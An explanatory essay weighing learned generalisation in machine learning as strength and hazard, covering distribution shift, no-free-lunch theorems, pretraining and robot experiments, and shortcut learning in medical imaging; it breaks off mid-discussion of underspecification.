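# Learned generalisation in deployed machine learning: when it is a strength and when it is a risk

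## What it means for a learned system to generalise

A machine-learning system generalises when it produces acceptable outputs on inputs that were not in its training data. Engineers who build products on such systems consider this the systems' chief strength, because nobody can write a rule for every photograph, sentence or road scene that will come up. Safety engineers see the same property as a hazard, because they cannot predict what the system will do in a situation nobody has tested.

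A learned system gets its rule from examples rather than from a programmer. In supervised learning, which most of the theory addresses, each example pairs an input x (an email, say) with the right answer y (spam or not spam). A training algorithm then searches a large family of functions for one, h, whose outputs match the answers. In a neural network, which may have billions of adjustable numbers, the family contains one function for every setting of those numbers. The user wants h to give good answers for new emails, not just to reproduce the training answers, which a lookup table could do.

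### Empirical risk and true risk

The theory begins with a loss function L, which puts a cost on giving the output h(x) when the right answer is y. In the simplest case the cost is 0 for a correct output and 1 for a wrong one. The true risk of h is its average loss over everything the source of the data could produce:

R(h) = E[ L(h(X), Y) ]

Here X and Y are a random input and its answer, and E is the average over their joint probability distribution. Nobody knows that distribution. A developer has only a sample of m examples, and so computes the empirical risk, the average loss on the sample:

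R_emp(h) = (1/m) · [ L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ) ]

A spam filter that misclassifies 20 emails out of 1,000 has an empirical risk of 0.02. Training lowers this number on the training examples, but a flexible enough function can reach zero by memorising them. The developer therefore estimates the true risk on a test set that played no part in training.

Generalising from a sample to its source assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution that will supply future cases. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) singles out this assumption as a safety concern. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, calls it a contract that deployment often breaks.

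While the contract holds, the guarantees can be surprisingly good. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, work with a bound of this kind. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R_emp(h) + √[ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ]

where K is, roughly, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes h. Take a classifier that compresses to one kilobyte (8,000 bits) and a million training examples. With 95 per cent confidence its true error exceeds its training error by no more than about 5.3 percentage points. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so a very large network can still earn a useful guarantee if the function it has learned is simple. But both risks refer to a single distribution, and the guarantee lapses when the source changes.

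### Inside and outside the training distribution

*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) describes a program that learns to translate English into French from United Nations documents. Translating new UN documents tests whether it generalises within the training distribution. Translating requests from the public, which have more colloquial phrasing and longer or shorter sentences, tests whether it generalises out of distribution (OOD), although the task is nominally the same.

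If P is the training distribution and Q the distribution in deployment, Zhao writes the risk in deployment as

R_Q(h) = R_P(h) + Δ(h)

where Δ(h) is the price of the change. Classical theory controls how far a sample misleads about R_P. About Δ it offers nothing without further assumptions. The price can be high because the new inputs fall where there were no training data, because the right answers now follow another rule, or because the model relied on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general.

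Arjovsky illustrates the shortcut with a thought experiment. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can classify most of them correctly by background colour and then fail on a cow standing on a beach. But if the background matches the animal in 90 per cent of the pictures and the animal's shape matches it in all of them, unlimited data from that source would lead the network to rely on shape. The failure comes from training on finite data with a model that has more parameters than examples.

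Nobody can list all the conditions a system might face, so Arjovsky scores it by its worst case, the highest risk it has in any environment from a fixed family of possible ones. The score therefore depends on which environments the family includes. A family that includes environments with arbitrary answers makes the task impossible, as Zhao points out, while a narrow one may omit the shift that actually occurs. Arjovsky concludes that out-of-distribution generalisation is unsolvable without assumptions about the task.

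Commercial models pose a more basic difficulty because outsiders cannot inspect the training data and so cannot check what lies outside it. For closed models, *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, infers that a case is out of distribution from a drop in performance, provided that the drop falls within the range that open models show. This is a reasonable way to assemble hard test cases, but it cannot show that closed models do worse out of distribution, because it uses the drop to classify the cases.

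### Kinds of distribution shift

The parts of a joint distribution over inputs and answers can change separately. The first three rows below follow Zhao's classification, and the fourth adds the case where the list of answers is out of date.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs (covariate shift) | How often each kind of input occurs | The right answer for a given input | A pedestrian detector that learned from summer streets runs in snow |
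| Changed class frequencies (label shift) | How common each answer is | What the members of each class look like | A flu classifier that learned from winter patients stays in use through July |
| Changed relation between input and answer (concept shift) | The right answer for a given input | Possibly nothing | The same flat sells for less after interest rates rise |
| New classes | The set of possible answers | Possibly the look of the old classes | A waste sorter that knows glass, paper and metal receives a battery |

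The damage varies widely from row to row. Suppose the flu classifier flags 90 per cent of patients who have flu and 10 per cent of those who do not. In a winter week when 30 per cent of patients have flu, 79 per cent of its flags are correct. In July, when 2 per cent have flu, only about 16 per cent of its flags are correct, even though the classifier has not changed and patients with flu look the same as before. A clinic that knows the new frequency can correct for this with arithmetic, but the waste sorter's errors cannot be corrected this way because every answer available to it is wrong.

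Real deployments mix different kinds of shift. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model from elsewhere may have different scanners, a different mix of diseases and different diagnostic habits, all at once. Zhao warns that people name a shift and forget to check the part they assume stayed fixed. Correcting for covariate shift does little good if the relation between input and answer has also changed.

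### The sine and the parabola

A small example shows why a test set can miss all this. Suppose the true relation is y = sin x, every data point comes from the interval between 0 and π, and a developer fits the parabola 4x(π − x)/π². Both curves start at 0, peak at 1 in the middle and return to 0, and they differ by less than 0.06 everywhere on the interval. Outside it they diverge quickly. At 3π/2 the sine is −1 and the parabola is −3, and at 2π the sine is 0 and the parabola is −8.

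A test set drawn from the interval barely separates the two curves, because their mean squared difference there is only about 0.0013. If the measurements have random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise alone adds 0.01 to each curve's mean squared error, and a tester would need roughly 125 test points for the parabola's disadvantage to reach two standard errors.

More test points would settle that case, but not every case. The function |sin x|, the sine with its negative stretches flipped upward, equals sin x everywhere from 0 to π, but at 3π/2 it is +1 and sin x is −1. No test set from that interval, however large, can distinguish the two functions. This is a small example of underspecification, in which many models fit the training and test data equally well but behave differently in deployment.

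Zhao's general proof uses a region of inputs that has probability zero in training and more than zero in deployment. It compares two worlds whose right answers agree outside the region and are opposite inside it. Both worlds produce the same training data, so a learning algorithm returns the same function in both, and that function does badly on the region in at least one of them.

### Inductive bias and the no-free-lunch theorems

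The method's inductive bias therefore determines what a model does where the data are missing. Given the same points above, a method that searches quadratic polynomials will return a parabola, and one that searches sine waves will return a sine wave. A neural network's inductive bias is harder to identify because it comes from the architecture and the training procedure together.

The no-free-lunch theorems, a group of results from the 1990s due mainly to David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer, formalise this point. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner has tasted six kinds and must predict whether each of the other two is tasty. Those two have four possible combinations of tasty and not tasty. Whatever the learner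 predicts, it gets both right in one combination, one right in two, and neither right in the last. With equal weight on the four combinations, its average error on the unseen bowls is exactly one half, the same as for a coin flip. This holds both for a method that continues the pattern in the data and for one that always predicts the opposite.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. The weakness in his argument is that it treats every labelling of the unseen cases as equally likely, which assumes that the seen cases carry no information about them and therefore that learning is impossible. Wolpert answered that anyone who prefers another weighting must justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the burden is on him, since equal weighting is also an assumption, and their argument seems stronger.

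A weaker statement still holds, which is that any algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. Every such algorithm therefore has a bias that determines where it will succeed. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods also take as input a class of candidate functions that the user chooses, and that theory can justify these methods relative to that choice. Whether the class is suitable then depends on the application. Testing on held-out data does not avoid bias either. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) treats scientists' preference for such tests as itself a bias towards some kinds of target function over others.

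Goldblum and colleagues think this has very little bearing on practice. Nearly all the datasets in an average that weights every dataset equally are incompressible noise. The chance that a random string of bits can be described in at least 20 fewer bits than it contains is below two in a million. Real datasets compress well, and neural networks favour simple patterns. When the team rearranged tables of data on advertising clicks and airline delays into images, networks designed for photographs still generalised after training on them, with provable bounds. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave much higher probability to number sequences generated by short formulas, and larger versions showed a stronger preference. Even untrained networks of the same design shared this preference.

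This is a strong reason to expect one kind of learner to do well on many tasks, but a weaker reason to trust a given model outside its data, and the paper treats these as separate questions. Simplicity also depends on the language used for the description. The parabola is shorter to describe in a language with only arithmetic, and the sine is shorter in one with a built-in sine function, so a preference for simplicity does not by itself give the right value at 2π.

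### Interpolation and extrapolation in many dimensions

With a single input variable, a fitted curve interpolates between the data points and extrapolates beyond them, and the usual advice is to trust interpolation and doubt extrapolation. The standard extension to more dimensions counts a prediction as interpolation if the new point falls inside the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains every training point, and as extrapolation if it falls outside. On a sheet of paper, the hull is the outline of a rubber band stretched around the points. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) divides the outside further, using "hyperpolation" for points that lie outside even the flat space the data span, such as a point above a plane that contains all the data.

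Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) showed in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that the convex hull of the training data is nearly useless as a guide to generalisation on images. A point lies outside the hull if it is further out than every training point in any one direction, and high-dimensional space has many directions. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point will probably fall inside the hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points. That is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions and about 10^115 for 784, the number of pixels in an image from the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits.

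Test images also mostly fell outside the hull of the training images in a trained network's internal representation, unless very few dimensions were kept. Using a 512-dimensional encoding of ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, the researchers found 90 per cent of test images inside the hull when they kept 10 dimensions, 26 per cent with 20 and 1 per cent with 30. The test images came from the same source as the training images, so a point can be well inside the training distribution and still outside the hull. The researchers conclude that extrapolation in this sense does not indicate poor performance.

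Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, argues that earlier work tested for interpolation in the wrong space. A point can lie between others along a curve but outside their convex hull, just as the middle of three beads on a bent wire lies off the straight line joining the other two. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the 128 numbers in a network's last hidden layer to 8, sometimes 4, without loss of accuracy. In that smaller space, the vast majority of test points fell inside the convex hull of the training points. Even there, nearness to training examples tracked accuracy better than hull membership did. The experiments used small networks on two simple image datasets, so it is unclear how far the finding extends to current models.

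Reducing the dimensions of data can mislead in either direction. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of the others, and found that this was not visible in the output of eight popular reduction methods. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) describes the reverse error, where a two- or three-dimensional projection can make ordinary samples look out of distribution. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) instead describes interpolation in terms of density. A model interpolates where training data are plentiful, and the flexibility that helps it there makes its behaviour arbitrary where information is missing. This description is more useful to an engineer, but whether data are plentiful around a given photograph still depends on how one measures the distance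 between photographs.

### Risk and epistemic uncertainty

Varshney and Alemzadeh define safety as reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty wherever an outcome would be bad enough to count as harm. Risk is the expected loss when the probabilities are known, as they are for a fair die. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, including ignorance of the probabilities themselves, as with a die whose weighting is unknown. Varshney and Alemzadeh keep the two apart because training minimises only risk, although some decision theorists hold that probabilities can express all uncertainty.

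They find epistemic uncertainty in several places. The deployment data may come from a different source than the training data, and that source may be unknown. Even when the source is the same, some regions of the data may be so rare that the training sample contains nothing from them, so the output there depends only on the model's inductive bias. They also include cases where a model is used only a few times, so a low average error rate gives little assurance. For example, a model with a true error rate of 1 per cent, applied to ten patients, has nearly a 10 per cent chance of making at least one mistake. But that figure follows from known odds, so by their definition it looks more like risk.

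Much of the disagreement about learned generalisation is about whether a deployment mostly involves cases like those already sampled or cases the samples don't cover. Varshney and Alemzadeh see little epistemic uncertainty when a system makes vast numbers of decisions and its developers can sample freely from the conditions in which it is used. For a surgical robot or a self-driving car, the space of possible outcomes is too large for any sample to cover even thinly.

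Engineers can respond by defining an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a system is meant to work safely, such as certain streets, in daylight, without snow. They describe these conditions in terms a person can check, but the training distribution is defined over pixels and sensor readings, so a system can be inside its ODD and still face inputs unlike any in its training data.

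## The case for relying on learned generalisation

Engineers who favour relying on learned generalisation argue that the alternatives do worse, though they rarely claim that it is always right. They give four reasons: nobody can list in advance all the situations a useful system will face, broad training makes many of those situations familiar, people buy these systems to handle cases nobody planned for, and a system that declines to act also does harm.

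### Situations nobody can list

A hand-written program covers the cases its programmers thought of. Suppose the programmers of a kitchen robot describe each scene by ten features, such as the lighting, the type of drawer handle and the clutter on the counter, and allow five values for each. That makes nearly ten million combinations, but none of them includes a drawer with no handle. The programmers can add a rule for that drawer after the robot fails to open it, but the next home will contain something else they left out.

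The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes older rule-based decision systems as poor at adapting to unknown scenarios. One of its examples is robots that feed people who need help eating. Earlier designs each handled one type of food, while recent ones that use machine learning adjust to different foods and to feedback from the person. In image recognition, engineers used to design by hand the features that a program looked for. Once neural networks learned the features from data, the error rate on ImageNet fell from 26 per cent to less than 3 per cent. This is good evidence that people could not write down what distinguishes one kind of object from another, but weaker evidence that learned features work in new conditions, because ImageNet's test images come from the same source as its training images.

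Supporters want to compare a learned system with the rules or people that would otherwise do the job, as robotaxi operators do when they compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. People are a demanding standard because, as *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) notes, they perform robustly even in conditions far from their prior experience, though it also lists bias and susceptibility to manipulation among human flaws. The result can depend heavily on the test conditions. The National Academies describe a drone race in which a controller that had learned by trial and error beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily beat it on a slightly altered track.

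The argument about unlisted situations also has a gap, because a training set is as finite as a rule book. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, call a deployment open-ended when nobody can list or bound the possible shifts at design time. They conclude that no method whose coverage is fixed at design time can cover such a deployment, including methods that depend on the reach of the training data. So the failure of rules does not show that learning succeeds. A learned system will produce some output for the drawer without a handle, where the rule book has none, but the quality of that output depends on the model's inductive bias.

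### What users pay for

Users want a translation program to translate sentences that nobody has translated before. A program that handled only sentences from its training data would be no more useful than a phrase book. Supporters conclude that generalisation is what such a product provides. Researchers also include generalisation in their definitions of quality. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey of large models trained on broad data, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) define reliability as performing the intended functions accurately, consistently and robustly, especially under conditions such as distribution shift. Some developers of language models apply the same reasoning to how models behave, and train them to use judgement rather than follow a list of rules.

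Generalisation is valuable, but customers also need it to be dependable. According to the National Academies, models trained on data from specific MRI scanners lose accuracy on data from other machines.

A system could avoid some of these errors by refusing to act in unfamiliar conditions, but then its work is left undone until a person takes over. A robot that stops at every unfamiliar cupboard, for example, leaves the dishes on the counter. The person may not be a reliable substitute. The National Academies cite studies in which human monitoring broke down as tasks became more complex and the number of robots grew.

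### Pretraining and image classifiers

Supporters respond to the problem of finite data by training on far more varied data. Developers use pretraining, a long first round of training on broad data, to make the training distribution cover most deployment conditions and so reduce Δ(h), the added error from distribution shift.

Image classification gave an early demonstration. In 2021 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. The researchers trained them on 400 million images from the web with their accompanying text, so that matching pairs received similar numbers and mismatched pairs did not. To classify a photograph, a user writes a short description of each category, such as "a photo of a zebra", and the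 program picks the description whose numbers are closest to the image's. The user can add a category by writing another description, without collecting a new set of labelled pictures.

CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network trained on the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled images, without using any of those labels. But its web data contained many captioned pictures of the same kinds of object. CLIP classified only 88 per cent of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly, fewer than a very simple classifier working on raw pixels, and a search of its training data found almost nothing resembling the digits. Radford and colleagues concluded that their method mostly sidesteps the problem of brittle generalisation, in the hope that a large enough dataset will contain everything.

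Later systems have built on this approach. Yang and colleagues treat CLIP as a founding example of models that place images and text in a shared space. Developers now train robots starting from models that already connect images with language.

### Robots in homes absent from training

Robots are a harder test of pretraining, because text and pictures from the web contain no motor commands. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, builds models that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, trained one such model partly on about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled, two-armed robots in about 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6 per cent of the examples came from other sources, including recordings of stationary robots, laboratory tasks, captioned images and questions about images. In use, the model first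 predicts the next step in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then the movements for that step.

The researchers tested the model in three real homes that had contributed no training data. The robots consistently succeeded at putting dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. Each score was an average over ten trials and gave partial credit (about 50 per cent for moving half the dishes, for example), so a robot could earn a high average without finishing the job every time.

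More informative experiments took place in mock homes. The team trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, using the same number of distinct training samples for each so that any difference would come from the variety of the data. Average performance generally improved with the number of locations. A control model trained on data from the test homes did about as well as the model trained on 104 other locations. This suggests that working in unfamiliar rooms reduced performance on these chores by little that the test could detect.

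Another version, trained on data from the test homes but without the data from other robots, captions and laboratory tasks, did significantly worse. Broad data from elsewhere helped more than data from the test homes, which is the strongest support here for the argument from pretraining. However, the chores were of the same kind as those in the training data.

Black and colleagues also tested whether the robot could pick up objects from categories missing from its robot data. Performance improved with more training locations, but more slowly than for familiar categories. Leaving out the web data made no significant difference to performance on the ordinary chores but clearly reduced it on these objects. The researchers conjecture that captions and pictures supply broad knowledge of objects the robots had never handled.

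### Tasks kept out of training

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a successor from the same company, extended the work from new rooms to new tasks. The researchers trained the model on a wider mixture of data, including failed attempts, videos of people and recordings of earlier models at work, but left out recordings from any test meant to measure generalisation. Each training example came with notes on how well and how quickly the robot had performed. Some also included a picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. When the robot is in use, a separate image-generating model can supply these pictures.

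In one experiment, the robot had to fold a shirt with two large industrial UR5e arms. The company had collected plenty of laundry data on smaller robots but none on these arms. The researchers gave the same task to ten human operators, who averaged 375 hours of practice at controlling robots remotely but had never tried to fold a shirt with this machine.

| | Average share of the task completed | Success rate |
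|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| π0.7 | 85.6% | 80% |

The model did more than copy the smaller robots. Operators of those robots had often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but on the larger arms the model used a vertical grasp, which suited those arms better. The comparison with people is unusually fair because neither the model nor the people had practised on the same machine. But the people worked by remote control, which is much harder than folding a shirt by hand.

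The model also performed short tasks for which nobody had collected robot data, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker and wiping a pair of headphones. It needed help with longer tasks. The robot failed when it was simply asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, but succeeded when a person talked it through the steps, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". For five tasks, the team then used records of these coaching sessions to train a component that issued the instructions itself, and the robot did roughly as well as it had with a live coach.

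The researchers also tested whether the model would follow an instruction that contradicted its training data, or act on the objects alone. In that data, rubbish always went into the rubbish bin and dishes into a tub for dirty dishes, so the researchers asked for the reverse. Earlier models struggled with this, and π0.7 did much better. But when the team asked it to move food from a microwave to a fridge, having collected data only for the opposite direction, it needed the generated pictures to succeed.

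Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90 per cent on tasks from the training data and fall to between 60 and 80 per cent on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. The failure rate therefore at least doubles in the new cases. A supporter would add that a robot programmed task by task would always fail at a task nobody had programmed. Both points are correct, and which matters more depends on the consequences of failure, which in a kitchen may be as minor as a dropped potato.

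To find out where the ability came from, the team also trained one version of the model without the 20 per cent of the robot data with the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20 per cent. The version that lost the varied data did substantially worse on new short tasks. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the company, goes further in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can figure out tasks*, arguing that once a model starts "remixing things in new ways", its capabilities grow more than proportionally to its data. The experiment supports the claim that variety matters, but it does not measure how fast capabilities grow with data.

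### How much was really new

The obvious objection to all these results is that the test cases may have been in the training data in some form. Each system faced situations that were only partly new.

| Test | New to the system | Not new |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP on ImageNet | The benchmark's own labelled examples | Captioned web pictures of the same kinds of object |
| π0.5 in real homes | Rooms, layouts and individual objects | The types of robot and the kinds of chore |
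| π0.7 folding a shirt | Any laundry task on these arms | Shirt folding on other robots, and other tasks on these arms |
| π0.7 on short tasks | The task, as far as the team could tell | Possibly similar movements under other labels |
| π0.7 with an air fryer | The whole task and the test kitchen | Similar appliances in videos of people and in outside datasets |

The simplest way to check whether a model's test score depends on copying is to search the training data for copies of the test items and see whether they raised the score. Radford and colleagues did this for 35 image datasets. The median overlap was 2.2 per cent, and it rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. This rules out outright copying as the explanation for the scores, but a search for duplicates does not detect training images that merely resemble test images, such as different photographs of similar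 zebras.

Researchers have dealt with near matches by retraining the model without them. In *Does CLIP's generalization performance mainly stem from high train-test similarity?* (2023), Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed pictures from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, until the remaining ones were no closer to the test images than ImageNet's training set is. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan and colleagues used a stricter filter that separated natural photographs from drawings and other renditions. Models trained on one style and tested on the other lost much of their advantage, and the team concluded that examples in the tested style had accounted for a significant part of the earlier performance.

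The two results are compatible. CLIP still performs well when its training data has no close matches to a test image, but much worse when the data has no images in the same style. Pretraining on the web therefore helps a model recognise a new zebra in a familiar style more than it helps with a zebra in an unfamiliar one.

Robot data are harder to check because a recording of one task may contain pieces of another. After the air-fryer test, the π0.7 team searched its data and found only two relevant episodes, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Ai and colleagues concede that they cannot say definitively which tasks were new, since related skills may appear under another label or as an incidental part of other work. They argue that generalising to new tasks consists of recombining familiar pieces, and that the practical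 benefit is the same whether or not a task was strictly new.

This reply is good enough for the owner of a robot that has just cooked a sweet potato, but less satisfactory for anyone deciding in advance which tasks to give the robot. Pretraining is still useful despite the overlap objection. But if success depends on whether the data contains the right pieces, and even the developers cannot tell whether it does, a good record on one set of new tasks gives limited guidance about the next.

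### Tools and checks around a model

Some requests lie beyond any amount of pretraining. A model whose training ended in June has no information about the news in July. Wang and colleagues argue that researchers have been too quick to respond to every shift by adjusting the model, and that they should build a larger system around it. They call such a system agentic if it does all of the following:

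- diagnose whether and in what way an input is out of distribution
- choose between different responses, such as updating the model, searching documents, splitting up the problem or declining to answer
- use a resource outside the model in at least one of those responses, such as a calculator or a person
- check the result and try something else if the check fails.

Their formal argument starts with a set R, which contains every input that some feasible setting of the model's parameters handles within a chosen error tolerance. They call its limit the parameter coverage ceiling. Another set, R_ext, contains every input that some sequence of outside resources handles, with or without the model's help. The reach of the whole system is then

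R_agentic = R ∪ R_ext

This is larger than R whenever the resources supply something the parameters cannot. Wang and colleagues call the proposition tautological, so the argument rests on the claims that important inputs lie outside R and that a real system can reach them.

Wang and colleagues place two kinds of input outside R, the set of inputs for which some feasible setting of the model gives the right answer. For questions that depend on missing facts, such as July's news, the claim is hard to dispute, since no adjustment can extract a fact that is in neither the model nor the new inputs. The claim is weaker for exact calculation, such as multiplying two twenty-digit numbers. The definition applies to one input at a time, and a network that always outputs the same product is right for any multiplication with that answer. The definition excludes such a network only if "feasible" means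 a setting that developers could find without already knowing the product, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have left the term informal.

The claim about real systems is the weaker one, because R_ext includes any input that some sequence of resources could handle, whether or not the system would choose that sequence. Suppose a model cannot handle 10 per cent of requests on its own, the diagnosis catches 70 per cent of these, and a document search fixes 80 per cent of those caught. The system recovers 5.6 of the 10 percentage points. Of the 4.4 that remain, 3 never trigger a search because the diagnosis missed them. The diagnosis is often itself a learned component facing the same unfamiliar input, so part of the generalisation problem moves to the diagnosis. To save time, Wang and colleagues suggest running the full loop only on inputs that the diagnosis flags, which makes the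 outcome depend on it even more.

Their paper reports no new experiments. It cites published gains from document search, calculators and self-checking, but acknowledges that many of these systems meet only part of its definition. It also concedes that searches can return the wrong document and that errors can build up over several steps. Its best reply is that a person can inspect a retrieved document or a calculator's output, but has nothing to check when a model alone gives a fluent wrong answer.

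The robot experiments offer some independent support. π0.7 completed the air-fryer task with spoken instructions and the reversed microwave task with generated pictures, without any new recordings of movements. But in the air-fryer test, a person recognised that the robot needed help and chose the steps, both of which Wang and colleagues want the system to do itself.

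## The case for treating learned generalisation as a hazard

A safety engineer can accept every result from the robot kitchens and still refuse to rely on the same ability where a mistake could injure someone. π0.7 succeeded at most new tasks, but nobody could predict which attempts would fail. A good test score shows only the average success rate under conditions like those of the test.

Failures under conditions that differ from training are also easy to miss. A conventional program often stops with an error message, but a neural network still gives an answer. Its wrong answers look just like its right ones, often with high stated confidence, so people who rely on the output get no warning.

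### What a safety argument needs

Safety engineers usually write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. To do this, they have to state in advance what the system will do and under which conditions. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), Abrecht, Hirsch and two colleagues at Bosch, a car parts supplier, explain why this is difficult for the neural networks that interpret camera images in automated cars.

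An accident can result from a chain of causes. Suppose the training data for a self-driving car's neural network contain no example of a certain kind of stop sign. This weakness has no effect until the car meets such a sign. The network then fails to recognise it, and the car may drive through the junction. But if the network mistakes the sign for another one that also means stop, the car stops and nobody notices the error, so the weakness can remain undetected through a great deal of testing.

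To break the chain in advance, engineers would need to know which conditions trigger a failure. They can describe an operational design domain in terms of weather, road types and traffic, but Abrecht and colleagues argue that this description is always coarse. At the level of pixels, the combinations are practically infinite, so developers cannot specify everything the data should contain. They can only record in many places and hope to capture the details they did not think of. The world also changes after the data is collected. For example, electric scooters arrived after many datasets were complete, and a detector trained on those datasets would generally label the riders as pedestrians.

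Standard training also counts every mistake equally, whereas a safety engineer multiplies how often an error occurs by how much harm it does. An error in one scene out of 100,000 that does a thousand times the usual harm adds as much risk as an ordinary error in one scene out of 100, but it barely changes the average accuracy.

The National Academies describe a 2018 case in which an automated Uber car in Arizona struck and killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle across the road at night. The car's vision system switched between labelling her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking.

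Abrecht and colleagues acknowledge that unknown conditions are a problem for every automated driving system, learned or not. The industry's standard requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, not zero, so their argument does not rule out learned components. Learned components pose an extra difficulty because engineers cannot read the rule a component has learned and check what it responds to. Experiments have shown several ways a network can pass its tests with a rule that fails elsewhere.

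### Shortcuts in chest X-ray models

Medical researchers have measured the problem from the cow-on-the-beach thought experiment in hospital data. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia using the NIH and Mount Sinai images, and kept the Indiana images for testing.

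The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model has 1. The network trained on both hospitals' images had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals, but 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

The explanation is that pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2 per cent) than in the NIH images (1.2 per cent), so a model could score well just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients only by hospital, without using the X-ray, would give an AUC of 0.861. They also trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of images from these two. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right,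 but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

This showed that the shortcut was available, but not that the pneumonia models used it. To test that, the researchers assembled five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall rate of pneumonia was 5 per cent in every set, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
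|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the models did on their own test sets, but they did no better in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the models used the hospital to predict pneumonia. The evidence that they became worse at detecting pneumonia is weaker, because Indiana had only 39 cases and the margins of error in the last column overlap.

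The pooled model's original score of 0.931 was high because it came from comparing patients across hospitals. Within Mount Sinai alone the model scored 0.805, and within the NIH alone 0.733, so with 0.815 in Indiana it did about as well there as it did at separating sick from healthy patients inside either training hospital. A doctor who took 0.931 as a measure of how well the model read X-rays would have trusted it too much.

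Later studies found the same problem with other diseases. During the pandemic, many teams reported accurate models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) found that such models were accurate on images from the sources they had trained on but poor on images from other sources. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (2024) describes some models that detected whether the patient was a child and another that detected whether the patient was lying down. Brandon Hill and colleagues, in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024), trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether the patient drank beer or ate refried beans. The networks did better than chance, although a knee contains no plausible sign of either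 habit.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

A shortcut leaves a trace in the data that an investigator can look for. With underspecification, the data leave several rules open and an accident of training decides between them. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google introduced the problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) with a simple model of an epidemic:

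dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D

Here I is the number of infected people, S the number still susceptible and N the whole population. β is the rate at which an infected person passes the disease on, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. We can estimate this difference from early data, but not β and D separately.

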